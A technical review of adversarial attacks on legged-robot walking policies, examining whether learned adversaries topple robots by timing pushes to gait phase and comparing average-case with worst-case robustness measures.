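This does not necessarily contradict the failure of orientation errors alone against the DARPA policy, because STAR could also falsify the leg readings and the target policies differed. Shi and colleagues had excluded leg readings from their attack because modern joint sensors have negligible errors, while orientation estimates are often wrong by a few degrees. An attack that can alter any sensor reading is a harder test for the policy, but it is less realistic unless someone has tampered with the robot's software.

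### From 94 percent to zero on a humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested their selective attack on two kinds of policy for a simulated Unitree G1. One kind walked over flat ground, slopes, stairs and broken terrain, using a map of the ground around it. The other imitated recorded human movements, from plain walking to dancing. A trial counted as a success if the robot finished without falling. The table gives success rates for both kinds combined.

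| Training of the policy | Under random disturbances | Under the selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |

Training with random disturbances raised the success rate against random disturbances by 17 percentage points but made no measurable difference against the adversary. The second column combines both tasks, so a rate of zero means that no walking or imitation policy survived a single trial.

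Zhang and colleagues let the random disturbances and the attack alter the same quantities within the same limits, which makes the comparison cleaner than a test in which the adversary can use more force. The drop from 94.4 percent to zero must therefore come from how the adversary combined and sequenced disturbances that the policy had already encountered individually.

The adversary received the policy's own inputs plus data available only in simulation, including the true speed of the robot's body. By contrast, Shi and colleagues gave their adversary against the DARPA policy only what the policy itself could see. Someone attacking a real G1 would have to estimate its speed, so the zero may overstate what an attacker could achieve outside the simulator.

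The adversary altered the robot's sensor readings, joint commands and motor torques but did not push it. Weakened torques can make a robot fall without any outside force, since a knee that produces less torque than expected may give way. The result is therefore strong evidence that training with random disturbances does not protect a humanoid against deliberately chosen ones, but only indirect evidence about pushes.

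A rate of zero also doesn't show how much weaker the adversary could have been and still succeeded. The policy might have survived if the limits had been 10 percent lower, or it might still have fallen at half of them. The hardware test on ANYmal was more informative here because it found one level at which the attack worked and another at which it did not.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an attack that disturbed the robot at every time step. It was stronger than the selective attack, but they preferred the selective one for training because constant attacks made the walking policy overcautious. The 2025 version and the 2026 paper report the same success rates from a single experiment, so they do not independently confirm each other.

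### The change from flat ground to stairs

In the earlier staircase example, the adversary did not attack the robot on flat ground, but toppled it with a few attacks as it prepared to climb. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the adversary can distinguish vulnerable states from stable ones.

The start of a staircase is a plausible weak point because the robot has to lift its foot higher than before and place it on a narrow surface. If the foot catches the edge, it stops while the body keeps moving. Even without an adversary, the walking policy trained with random disturbances got a physical G1 across the stairs in only 47 percent of trials.

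But the attack itself also becomes more powerful near stairs. The walking policy receives the heights of 121 points in a square metre around the robot, each measured relative to their average. The adversary can multiply all these heights by a factor. On flat ground they are close to zero, so this has almost no effect. If half the points lie on a 16 cm step, the height of the stairs in the hardware tests, the average is 8 cm above the floor, and the policy receives −8 cm for the lower points and +8 cm for the upper ones. A factor of 1.25 turns these into −10 cm and +10 cm, so the step appears to be 20 cm high.

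The adversary may therefore have waited partly because the robot was more vulnerable at the stairs and partly because one of its disturbances did not work until then. Limiting the attack to disturbances that are equally strong everywhere, such as altered torques, would separate the two explanations. The terrain in this example also changes only once, whereas a vulnerable window in the gait recurs with every stride.

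### Pushes on humanoids

Recent humanoid studies apply external forces, mostly with a fixed test procedure. *HAFO* (2025) reports tests on a G1 with steady and one-second forces from eight horizontal directions, each increased until the robot lost its balance. The HAFO policy, trained with gradually increasing forces, withstood stronger forces in most directions than the versions it was compared with.

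This procedure measures how the robot's robustness varies with the direction of the force, so it could reveal a weak side. It would probably miss a gait phase in which the robot is easier to topple, because a one-second force lasts two or three strides at the pace of Choi and colleagues' G1 policies and therefore spans every phase.

*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested policies for a two-legged robot by applying constant forces to its torso. The basic policy withstood only a narrow range of forces and was especially vulnerable to sideways and backward pushes. A separate test randomly disturbed the velocity commands of a robot walking at 0.5 m/s, and the success rate of a policy without adversarial training fell to 12 percent at the highest noise level. Because that policy failed so often under random disturbances, a successful attack on it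 would reveal much less than a successful attack on a policy that random disturbances rarely topple.

*ADP* tests kicks from four directions, from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s. A trial counts as a fall if the torso touches something, the base drops below 30 cm, or the body tilts by more than about 53 degrees. Even the weakest kick is three times the largest single-axis kick in Choi and colleagues' training. The test measures how hard a push the policy can usually survive, but its kicks are too strong to show whether a small, well-chosen push could topple the robot.

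In all three studies, the experimenters chose the test pushes in advance. In some humanoid studies with learned opponents, the disturbance comes from the robot's own body. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, trained the upper and lower body as opponents, with the legs trying to follow a commanded speed while the upper body followed recorded movements. Swinging arms can push on the pelvis at any point in the step. But the arms can only exert forces that the robot's own motors produce, and they can't add to its total momentum unless the feet push against the ground.

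In one case, a learned adversary has applied outside forces to a robot that has to balance on two feet, much as a humanoid does. Long and colleagues used their disturber on a quadruped that walks on its hind legs. But they wanted disturbances from which the robot could recover, whereas an adversary meant to measure worst-case robustness would have to push until the robot fell.

Extending the G1 attack to pushes would be technically simple, since its adversary already observes the robot's full state and would only need a horizontal force added to its outputs. Zhang and colleagues list disturbances to the robot's interaction with its surroundings as future work.

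## Is timing what topples the robot?

Learned adversaries topple robots that random pushes leave standing, and a natural explanation is that they pick the right moment of the step. The argument goes like this:

1. A robot's chance of recovering from a push depends on the gait phase at which the push comes.
2. A learned adversary can tell which phase the robot is in.
3. Learned adversaries topple robots with disturbances no larger than the random ones those robots survive.
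4. Learned adversaries therefore win by timing their pushes to swing or touchdown.

The conclusion implies that the robot would have stayed standing if the same pushes had come at other phases of the gait cycle. That could be false even if all three premises are true, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is well supported for two-legged walkers, including some with learned policies. *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion* (2020) found that simulated bipeds survived pushes early in the swing phase more often than late ones. But their largest detours from the path were smaller after late pushes, so which timing ranks as worse again depends on what the experimenter measures.

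A test with a single push time also can't distinguish a weak side from a weak phase of the gait cycle. In *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), every push on a walking humanoid lasted 0.12 seconds and came 15 seconds into the walk. The robot tolerated different forces from the left and from the right, which the paper attributes to the leg it was standing on when the push began. If so, the stronger and weaker sides should swap when the push comes half a cycle later.

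For trotting quadrupeds, the targets of most force attacks so far, the premise rests mainly on pendulum calculations.

The second premise is true, but an adversary that can observe the phase can also observe the torso's tilt and drift speed, and it may topple the robot by using those instead. The third is true of the simple ANYmal policy but less certain for pushes in general, because the DARPA policy withstood forces applied only to the robot's feet and the attack on the G1 used no pushes.

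### Reacting to the robot without timing the gait

The parts of a robot's state that matter here are its gait phase $\varphi$ and its deviation $e$ from the normal gait, such as extra tilt, unwanted sideways speed or a badly placed foot. An isolated random push usually hits the robot when $e$ is close to zero. An adversary that pushes repeatedly can push again before the policy has corrected the deviation caused by its last push.

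Such an adversary could simply push in whatever direction the torso is already tipping, a rule that doesn't use $\varphi$. Because the torso rocks with every step, the force would still rise and fall with the steps, and a plot of it would look carefully timed. As with any repeated pushes, the rhythm might matter even if the starting phase did not.

"Swing or touchdown" also excludes very little of the gait cycle. In an ideal trot, two feet are always in swing. If a pair of feet lands every 0.2 seconds, half of all moments are within 0.05 seconds of a touchdown. In the G1 gait described earlier, with its 0.344-second stride, one foot is in swing 70 percent of the time, so 70 percent of randomly timed pushes would come during swing.

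### What the main comparison leaves mixed together

Shi and colleagues' adversary reacted to the robot and changed its force faster than the standard push tests did. It could also choose the direction of its force and keep pushing for any length of time. The table sorts their force experiments on the simple policy by how often the force could change and whether the force depended on the robot's state.

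| How often the force could change | Force ignored the robot's state | Force depended on the robot's state |
|---|---|---|
| At most every 2 s | No falls | Not tested |
| Every 0.2 s | Only a single 0.2 s impact tested: no falls | Falls, but the adversary could also steer |
| Every 0.02 s | Not tested | Falls |

Persistence alone doesn't explain the falls, since the test with full-strength forces also pushed for long periods. Testing a random force that changes every 0.02 seconds would fill one gap in the table, but it would be weaker than the adversary overall because its pushes mostly cancel. If each push is drawn uniformly from −100 to 100 N, ten in a row typically add up to about 4 N·s along an axis, while an adversary that pushes at 100 N in one direction delivers 20 N·s in the same 0.2 seconds. A fair comparison needs random forces with the same strength and rhythm as the adversary's.

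Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, falsified the sensor readings of a simulated ANYmal in runs of up to four seconds. On flat ground, random noise caused no falls in ten runs, and their learned attack caused four. An older method also caused four. At each step, it applies the error that it calculates will most change the policy's output at that instant, without considering later steps or waiting for a better moment.

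Reacting to the robot was therefore enough to topple it, at least for sensor errors and as far as ten runs can show. The result doesn't rule out vulnerable phases of the gait, since an attack that is always on would cover them too, but it shows that an adversary can topple the robot without picking them out.

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto searched for changes to the joint torques that stayed fixed for the whole walk. These changes still defeated the simulated quadruped Ant. Shi and colleagues object that Ant is a simplified model and that such extreme joint faults are rare in practice. Even so, the attack's success cannot have depended on timing, because the changes were the same throughout the walk.

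### How a survey read the experiment

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) lists "gait-dependent vulnerability windows" among the reasons quadrupeds need their own security measures. Sabouri argues that a robot has less support while a leg is in swing, and that a newly placed foot may slip. Sabouri then cites Shi and colleagues, whose combined attacks worked where single types of attack failed, as "demonstrating that gait phase-dependent vulnerabilities can be systematically exploited."

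Shi and colleagues drew a different conclusion from that comparison, that "multiple modalities [types of disturbance] are essential in finding effective and subtle adversaries." Whether an attack needs two types of disturbance is a separate question from whether it needs to occur at a particular phase of the gait cycle, since an attack could combine commands and forces throughout the cycle or use a single type only at touchdown.

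Their paper breaks down its results by type of disturbance, terrain, force limit and adversary reward, but not by gait phase. The closest it comes is the example of the knee motor that exceeded its torque limit as a single foot touched down. That example shows when the motor was overloaded, but the attack may have destabilized the robot at a different time.

Sabouri is more cautious about what an attacker might do, writing that attacks synchronized with weak phases "could" succeed with little disruption. Sabouri also suggests that an attacker might read the robot's stride from a video feed. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the survey reports no experiment that tests it.

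### No record of when adversaries push

No published study appears to report the gait phases at which a learned adversary pushes a walking robot. Several come near it.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the most detailed record, a heat map of how strongly its STAR attack altered the readings for the body and each leg over 200 time steps, or two seconds. The map doesn't mark when the feet touched the ground, so its repeating pattern can't be matched to the robot's steps. Zhang, Duan and colleagues did plot the robot's motion during an attack, using its body height and the speed of its lower front legs, but they didn't plot the attack's strength alongside it.

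For one fall of the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues published separate charts of the attack and the joint movements. Lining these up might show when in the gait cycle the attack came, but the attack altered commands and orientation readings, and one fall is little evidence of whether attacks tend to come at a particular phase. On the G1, Zhang, Cao and colleagues recorded exactly when their adversary became active, but they related those times to the staircase, not to the movement of the robot's feet.

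A proper record would be cheap to make, since a simulator knows the force and the foot contacts at every time step. For each part of the gait cycle, researchers could calculate

$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{share of the total impulse delivered in that part}}{\text{share of the time spent in that part}}$$

A value of 1 means no preference. If a robot spends 70 percent of its time on one foot and receives 70 percent of the impulse during that time, the adversary isn't favouring single support. The count should stop once the robot is beyond recovery, because a falling robot no longer has a normal gait cycle. The two legs and the push directions also need separate counts, or opposite preferences could cancel out.

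Even a strong preference would not prove that timing caused the falls, since an adversary's pushes tend to follow the gait anyway.

### Three experiments that could settle it

Researchers could record the forces from a successful attack and apply them again from the same starting state, with no adversary reacting to the robot. If the robot stays up, the attack depended on continual feedback, and this method can't isolate timing. If it falls, they could replay the attack at other phases of the gait by delaying the whole sequence by 0.02 seconds, then 0.04, and so on through the cycle. A 0.4-second trot cycle would need 20 versions.

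If the robot falls in all 20 trials, its phase at the start of the attack doesn't matter. If it falls only with short delays, a delay of one full cycle should make it fall again. If the robot stays up after that delay, the attack depended on a one-time event, such as a bad foothold, and not on the gait phase. Delaying the sequence by half a cycle and swapping left and right should also work on a policy that treats both sides alike. Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a term in training to encourage their policy to do this.

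The delayed versions also give the fair comparison that the table lacks, because they have the same forces and rhythm as the original. The test works best on short attacks, because once a push makes the robot step early or late, the remaining pushes no longer come at their intended phases of the gait cycle.

Researchers could limit each of five adversaries to pushing during a different fifth of the gait cycle, as defined by the actual foot contacts, and find the lowest force limit at which each could topple the robot. Timing would clearly matter if the adversary confined to touchdown needed 40 N and the others needed 90 N, but it would matter little if all five needed about the same force.

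Each adversary has to be trained under its own restriction, because one trained on the full gait cycle and then limited to a fifth of it would not have learned to topple the robot with pushes in that fifth alone. A sixth adversary, allowed to push at a random fifth of all time steps, would show how much of the difficulty comes from having less time to push.

Allowing only one push per episode would prevent pushes from building on each other. The push would have to last longer than one time step to have much effect. At 100 N, a push of 0.1 seconds delivers 10 N·s.

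This experiment doesn't need a learned adversary. Testing each combination of 20 gait phases and 16 push directions 30 times takes 9,600 trials, or ten batches on a simulator that runs 1,024 robots at once. Repeating this at several push strengths would map the vulnerable window directly, and researchers could then check whether a learned adversary's pushes fall inside it. If the map showed no weak phase, timing might still matter for a robot that is already off balance. Researchers could test this with the restricted adversaries.

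### Does the adversary know too much?

One objection to all of these attacks is that they rely on information unavailable to a real disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a passer-by. They all need the robot's joint angles, and some need more. STAR, for example, requires full access to the policy's network.

Shi and colleagues' slowed adversary toppled the simple policy without any joint readings. So an adversary doesn't need detailed knowledge of the robot, at least when it can also steer and the policy was trained without random pushes.

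But this answer weakens the case for timing. At five outputs a second, the slowed adversary gets only two per 0.4-second trot cycle. It could perhaps time its pushes coarsely, pushing one way while one diagonal pair of feet is down and the other way while the other pair is down, but it could not reliably aim at a touchdown. Anyone who cites this result as evidence that the attacks are realistic has to accept that at least one of them worked without precise timing.

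### Touchdown in simulation and on hardware

Another objection is that simulators are least reliable at touchdown. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021) measured the ground forces under a simulated two-legged robot and found a large spike at the start of each stance. They set it aside because its size was "largely defined by the tuning of the simulation contact model." An adversary that learned to push at touchdown might be exploiting that tuning. The simulated foot could also grip too well, which would hide a real weakness.

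Shi and colleagues' hardware test offers only limited reassurance, because it left out forces. Researchers could run a partial check without a robot by repeating a force attack with several settings for ground stiffness and friction, or in a different simulator, and seeing whether the vulnerable phase stays the same.

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) raise another problem with simulated pushes. The force often keeps its direction as the robot turns, and the experimenter sets how long it lasts. In a real collision, the robot's response helps determine how long contact lasts.

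The pushes came from a ram driven by compressed air, a device borrowed from car-safety and helmet research. The 6.4 kg ram struck the front of a Digit humanoid 36 times in total as the robot walked in place under three different controllers. Over the range tested, the ram's top speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the expected value. At 3.2 m/s it carries about 20 N·s of momentum, the same as the push in the earlier examples, though the robot may receive more or less depending on how the ram rebounds.

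The controller with a learned step planner recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. The manufacturer's controller fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. Gait phase is an obvious possible explanation, but so are small differences in the robot's posture or in where the ram landed. Weng and colleagues do not identify the cause.

They labeled each impact by the standing foot and by whether the other foot was rising or falling, with a separate label for double support. With five phases and three controllers, each combination got an average of 2.4 impacts, which is far too few to show a pattern. They chose not to control the phase because each controller has its own gait, and they consider it "unfair" to force a test at a specific walking phase. That makes sense for ranking controllers, but finding out whether phase matters requires either choosing the phase of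 each impact or collecting enough impacts to sort by phase afterwards.

Timing a push looks feasible for a slow walker. The robot drifted a little as it stepped, so the delay between the ram's top speed and the impact varied by about 0.03 seconds around an average of 0.045 seconds. This variation is less than a tenth of a 0.4-second step, but more than a quarter of the 0.12-second swing of a fast-stepping G1.

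Newer hardware tests have not filled the gap. *Booster Lab* hits its robot hard with a 10 kg ball but does not report the gait phase at impact. A ball released from 1.3 metres takes at least half a second to fall, so hitting the robot at a chosen phase would require predicting its gait more than a full G1 stride ahead. The moving platform used with Cassie can start at a chosen phase, but it shifts the ground instead of pushing the body.

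None of these devices can reproduce a force that changes every 0.02 seconds. The ram could still test the simplest version of the timing claim by delivering single impacts of equal strength at two phases of the gait cycle, one that simulation predicts to be safe and one that it predicts to be dangerous. Thirty impacts at each phase would usually be enough to tell a fall rate of 20 percent from one of 60 percent.

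## Why random pushes and average scores miss the vulnerable moments

Researchers usually test a walking policy by pushing it many times and reporting the percentage of pushes it survives. That percentage can be close to 100 even if a modest push at the right moment always topples the robot. Training also optimizes an average, so it tends to leave such weaknesses in place.

### Two measures of robustness

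*Average-case robustness* is the share of randomly drawn pushes that the policy survives. If $s(\varphi, d, J)$ is the probability of surviving a push of impulse $J$ in direction $d$ at gait phase $\varphi$, and the test draws its pushes from a distribution $p$, then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(\varphi,\, d,\, J)\,\sim\, p}\big[\,s(\varphi, d, J)\,\big]$$

Worst-case robustness is the lowest of the toppling thresholds $I(\varphi, d)$ defined earlier:

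$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\varphi,\, d}\, I(\varphi, d)$$

The first is a percentage and depends on how the tester draws the pushes. The second is in newton-seconds and does not.

Suppose that a policy withstands 30 N·s almost everywhere but has one weakness. During 5 percent of the gait cycle, a push of 16 N·s in 10 percent of directions is enough to topple it. In a 0.4-second trot cycle, that is a window of 0.02 seconds and a sector of 36 degrees. A tester draws phases and directions evenly, and impulses evenly between 0 and 20 N·s. Only the top 20 percent of impulses are strong enough to exploit the weakness, so the share of pushes that cause a fall is

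$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.001$$

The policy therefore survives 99.9 percent of pushes, although in the worst case it withstands pushes about half as strong as those it withstands elsewhere. The table compares it with three other policies in the same test.

| Where the policy falls | Average-case robustness | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 N·s, in 5% of phases and 10% of directions | 99.9% | 16 N·s |
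| From 16 N·s, in 1% of phases and 10% of directions | 99.98% | 16 N·s |
| From 2 N·s, in 5% of phases and 10% of directions | 99.55% | 2 N·s |
| From 19 N·s, at every phase and in every direction | 95% | 19 N·s |

As the weak part of the cycle shrinks, the average approaches 100 percent but the worst case stays at 16 N·s. If a 2 N·s push becomes enough to topple the robot, the average drops by only 0.35 percentage points. The last policy has no weak moment, yet it has the lowest average and the best worst case, so the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders.

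Neither formula covers several pushes in a row. Long and colleagues take a measure for that from H-infinity control, the largest ratio of total cost to total force that any disturbance strategy $d$ can achieve:

$$\sup_{d \neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,[C_t]}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_t \rVert}$$

The cost measures poor walking, so a policy can have a high ratio even if the robot never falls. Finding the policy with the lowest ratio is hard, so Long and colleagues settle for one that keeps the ratio below a chosen bound.

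### One push in a thousand

If a random push has a 1-in-1,000 chance of toppling the robot, 1,000 pushes cause one fall on average. The chance that they cause none is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. A tester needs about 3,000 pushes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

The same arithmetic gives a plausible upper limit on the fall rate when a test produces no falls. If the true fall rate is $r$, $n$ pushes produce no falls with probability $(1-r)^n$. This probability drops to 5 percent when $r$ is about $3/n$, so higher rates are implausible.

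| Trials without a fall | Highest plausible fall rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 98% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The simple ANYmal policy that Shi and colleagues attacked had not failed in 1,000 trials. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026) report in *SafeMind* that a quadruped pushed with 50 N did not fall in 200 trials. They call this kind of stress test "rare-event and adversarial", but the force was a fixed test condition, not one chosen by an adversary. Two of the controllers they compared with SafeMind failed in 3 to 8 percent of episodes in these tests. Two hundred trials are enough to show a difference of that size, but about four times out of five they would miss a failure that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each trial.

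Hardware tests are usually much smaller. In *ReLoco* (2026), experimenters kicked a humanoid as it walked or ran, without measuring the force of the kicks. The robot kept or resumed its commanded motion in all 20 trials, but this 100 percent success rate includes four trials (20 percent) in which it fell and got back up.

Even rare falls matter when a company operates many robots. Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 pushes a day, distributed like those in the test. If one push in 1,000 causes a fall, the fleet will have about ten falls a day. After 1,000 trials without a fall, the company still can't rule out 30 falls a day, and after only 200 it can't rule out 150. To be confident of less than one fall a day, it would need about 30,000 trials without a fall. A simulator that runs 1,024 robots at once could complete them in 30 batches, but a hardware test at one push a minute would take 500 hours.

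### Several pushes in a row

Random testing is even less likely to find a weakness that takes a sequence of pushes to exploit. The slowed adversary of Shi and colleagues changed its output about seven times before the robot fell. Suppose that each of seven pushes has to point into the right quarter of all directions, whichever quarter that is at the time. Random pushes do this with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^7 = \frac{1}{16{,}384}$$

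or about 6 in 100,000. If each push also has to come from the stronger half of the range, the chance falls to about 1 in 2.1 million.

These odds depend heavily on how precise the sequence has to be. If the robot still falls when one of the seven pushes points the wrong way, the chance rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 134 in 100,000. Nobody has measured how many mistakes a successful attack can tolerate, so the seven-push example shows only how quickly the odds shrink, not what they are for a real robot.

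The chance was zero in the standard tests that Shi and colleagues ran, because none of them could fit seven different pushes into 1.4 seconds.

### Why training leaves the weakness in place

Rare falls hardly affect the average reward that training maximizes. In the training setup of Choi and colleagues, each robot receives a kick every 250 time steps. The discount of 0.99 gives all future steps a combined weight of 100 immediate steps, which contain 0.4 kicks on average. If one kick in 1,000 topples the robot and it earns no reward afterward, the weakness lowers the training objective by 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.04 percent. If the only fix were a wider, slower gait that reduced the reward at every step by 0.1 percent, the policy with the weakness would score better. Shi and colleagues point out that performance goals, such as matching the commanded speed, often dominate the rewards of walking robots.

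The falls are also hard to learn from. Each update in that training run uses about 24,600 time steps, which include about 98 kicks. A weakness that 1 in 1,000 kicks triggers therefore causes a fall about once every ten updates, and the policy has changed slightly by the next fall.

Harmful sequences are rarer still. If Choi and colleagues had instead applied random forces that changed five times a second, their run would have included about 37 million forces. The seven-push sequence described above would have occurred about 2,250 times if only direction mattered, and about 18 times if each push also had to be strong. Shi and colleagues suspected that simple randomization would hardly cover such sequences, and their adversary toppled a robot whose policy had been trained with random forces that changed at this rate.

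In a related argument, Long and colleagues say that random forces ignore what the robot is doing and so seldom push it in the direction that would nearly topple it, which leaves too few difficult cases in the training data. They compared a quadruped policy trained on random forces with one trained against a learned disturber. Under a random force of up to 100 N that changed as often as the controller's commands, the two policies followed their commanded speed about equally well on rough slopes. The researchers then trained a new disturber against each finished policy. The policy trained on random forces failed at the first attack, while the other withstood many.

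The random forces changed quickly too, so rapid change alone doesn't explain the failures, although random forces have the handicap of largely cancelling out.

Training with a wider range of random pushes would hit the weakness more often, but the policy would learn mostly from falls caused by stronger pushes. Suppose the impulses in the first example went up to 40 N·s instead of 20. Random pushes would then hit the weakness in 3 cases out of 1,000, three times as often as before. But impulses of 30 N·s or more topple the robot at any phase, so a quarter of all pushes would make it fall regardless of timing.

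Drawing strong pushes more often helps only slightly, because the phase and direction are still random. Banuş and colleagues take three quarters of their training kicks from the upper half of the current range. In the example, this would raise the share of pushes from the top fifth of impulses from 20 to 30 percent, and the weakness would come up 1.5 times per 1,000 pushes.

Training with strong pushes can also cause problems. Long and colleagues found that training collapsed if large random forces came too early, so they raised the limit gradually from 0 to 100 N. A policy that has to be ready for a violent push at any moment may also walk too cautiously. Shi and colleagues warn that this can happen when too many of the simulated robots face a learned adversary. Wider ranges of random pushes could plausibly have the same effect, but the warning is not based on a test of them.

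### When the average is the right score

Most robots will never face an adversary that reads their joint angles. People in a warehouse bump into a robot without regard to its gait phase, and the operator mainly cares how often it falls. In the fleet that receives 10,000 pushes a day, the policy with a 99.9 percent average falls about ten times a day. The policy with the best worst case has no weak moment, because toppling the robot takes at least 19 N·s at every phase, but it falls about 500 times a day.

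The average is therefore the right score if nobody chooses the pushes and the test samples them from the same distribution the robot will face in use. The second condition can be hard to meet because some disturbances are synchronized with the gait even though nobody times them. A foot can catch on an obstacle only during swing, and it slips most easily at touchdown. Evenly spaced ridges may meet the foot at the same phase of every step, and a person guiding the robot by the arm may fall into step with it.

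In the example, the weak phases make up 5 percent of the cycle. If every push came during those phases, the fall rate would rise 20-fold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and the fleet would have 200 falls a day instead of ten. A test that spread pushes evenly over the cycle would still score the policy at 99.9 percent.

Worst-case robustness has the opposite problem, because it doesn't reflect how often the worst case occurs. If one push in ten million hits a weakness, a robot in the fleet falls because of it about once in three years, and the developers probably have more important problems to fix. The measured value also depends on how well the tester has searched and on which disturbances count. Shi and colleagues exclude extreme ones, such as a force of 10,000 N on a 50 kg robot, because developers would learn nothing useful about the policy from a fall under such a force.

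Testers should choose between policies by worst-case robustness when someone could aim the pushes, or when an ordinary disturbance might synchronize with the gait. Otherwise the average score matters more, but only if the testers also know whether falls cluster at one phase of the gait cycle. If they do, moving the robot to a different environment could make falls much more common.

### How recent studies score push recovery

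Some recent tests cannot reveal a weak gait phase because they push a standing robot. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a standing humanoid absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 N with its ankles, used its hips for pushes up to 200 N, and took a step for pushes up to 300 N.

*RecoverFormer* (2026) counts a trial as a success if a humanoid tilts no more than 45 degrees and returns to stable standing within 10 seconds. The robot recovered from every 0.1-second push of up to 100 N, in 200 trials at each force with pushes from eight directions. If the trials were split evenly, each direction had 25 at each force, and 25 trials without a fall can't rule out an 11 percent fall rate for pushes from that direction.

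A single total can also hide the difference between one push and several. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) compares a new controller for standing humanoids with an older one that steps more readily. Over 80 runs, the new controller recovered 65 times and the older one 62.

| Type of run | New controller | Older controller |
|---|---|---|
| Single push (56 runs) | 50 | 45 |
| Successive pushes (24 runs) | 15 | 17 |

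The new controller did better overall because most runs had only one push. It did slightly worse with successive pushes, which are closer to what a learned adversary does, but the difference was two runs and could easily be chance.

Tests on walking robots could reveal a weak phase, but few are set up to do so.

| Study | Score | Gait phase of the push |
|---|---|---|
| *ADP* | Success rate averaged over four directions | Not stated |
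| *SafeMind* | Number of falls in 200 trials at 50 N | Not stated |
| *P-BFM* | Share of trials that regain heading and speed | Same clock time in every trial |
| *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* | Largest survivable force in each of four directions | Same clock time in every trial |
| Banuş and colleagues | Mean survival over 60 combinations of direction and size | Random, with all phases pooled |
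| *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* | Largest survivable speed change in each of 12 directions | Four set phases, reported separately |

Only the Cassie study, the last of these, both controls the gait phase of the push and reports results for each phase. Its controllers are not learned, so the table contains no phase-by-phase score for a learned policy.

Averaging over directions can hide a weak side. *ADP* reports a success rate of 91.4 percent for kicks of 3.0 m/s. A policy could match that figure if it never fell when kicked in three of the four directions but fell in about a third of trials in the fourth. The study's 80 percent threshold is also an average, and could include a direction in which the robot falls almost four times out of five. Testing only four fixed directions also leaves gaps of 90 degrees between pushes. If a weak sector 36 degrees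 wide is equally likely to face any direction, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the four pushes falls inside it.

Pushing at a fixed time can also miss vulnerable moments. In the *Online iLQR-MPC* study, every push caught the humanoid on the same foot. It withstood 175 N from left to right but only 80 N from right to left, and the abstract gives only the higher figure as its sideways limit. If these limits swap when the robot stands on its other foot, its limit over the whole gait cycle is at most 80 N in either direction, less than half the figure in the abstract.

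*P-BFM* pushes its humanoid from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds into each recorded movement it imitates, with one trial for each combination of movement, terrain and force. Different movements are at different points of a step after 2 seconds, so the test probably covers many phases. But each combination is tested at only one phase, so a failure could be due to the movement, the terrain or the timing. The score also measures whether the robot regains its heading and speed, and the paper warns against reading it as a general rate of recovery from falls.

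The most thorough of these scores comes from the disturbance grid of Banuş and colleagues, who kicked a simulated quadruped in six directions at ten sizes from 0.5 to 5.0 m/s. They ran 100 trials of each of the 60 combinations for every trained policy. On average, the learned controller survived 77.29 percent of trials, and a controller built from equations survived 50.35 percent. They describe the average as the expected survival rate for a tested combination picked at random. They stress that it depends on the chosen grid and treat it as secondary to the full results.

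The average score depends heavily on which kick speeds the grid includes. The learned controller survived every kick up to 2.0 m/s, so 24 of the 60 combinations contributed a perfect score. The same controller would have averaged 100 percent on a grid that stopped at 2.0 m/s and 62 percent on one that started at 2.5 m/s.

Such an average could hide a vulnerable window. Suppose that in one of the six directions, even the weakest kick toppled the robot during 5 percent of the cycle. This would lower the grid score by at most 0.83 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.15 points across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

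Banuş and colleagues' results show that a small change in the average can hide a large change in one direction. When they trained a policy that could not adjust the pace of its steps, the grid score dropped by only 1.12 points, but the upward kick that the robot survived half the time became 0.62 m/s weaker.

In *Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Esteban, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) pushed a simulated humanoid with random horizontal forces for 0.1 seconds and checked whether it was still standing 4 seconds later. Their controller, which plans the motion of the whole body, stayed up in 62 percent of trials, and a simpler one based on a pendulum model stayed up in 30 percent. They note that spreading the pushes evenly over the gait cycle "blurs the boundary between falls and successes", because the same push can be harder to survive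 at one moment than at another.

Their settings suggest that averaging over push times could hide large differences in the robot's vulnerability. The planned steps last 0.35 seconds, and the planned height of the centre of mass is 0.62 m. In the pendulum model, a disturbance at the start of such a step grows fourfold by touchdown, although an early push also leaves more time to move the foot, which offsets some of the growth.

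The blur contains useful information. If nothing but the phase varies between trials, the share of pushes of size $J$ in direction $d$ that the robot survives is

$$S_d(J) = \text{share of phases } \varphi \text{ with } I(\varphi, d) > J$$

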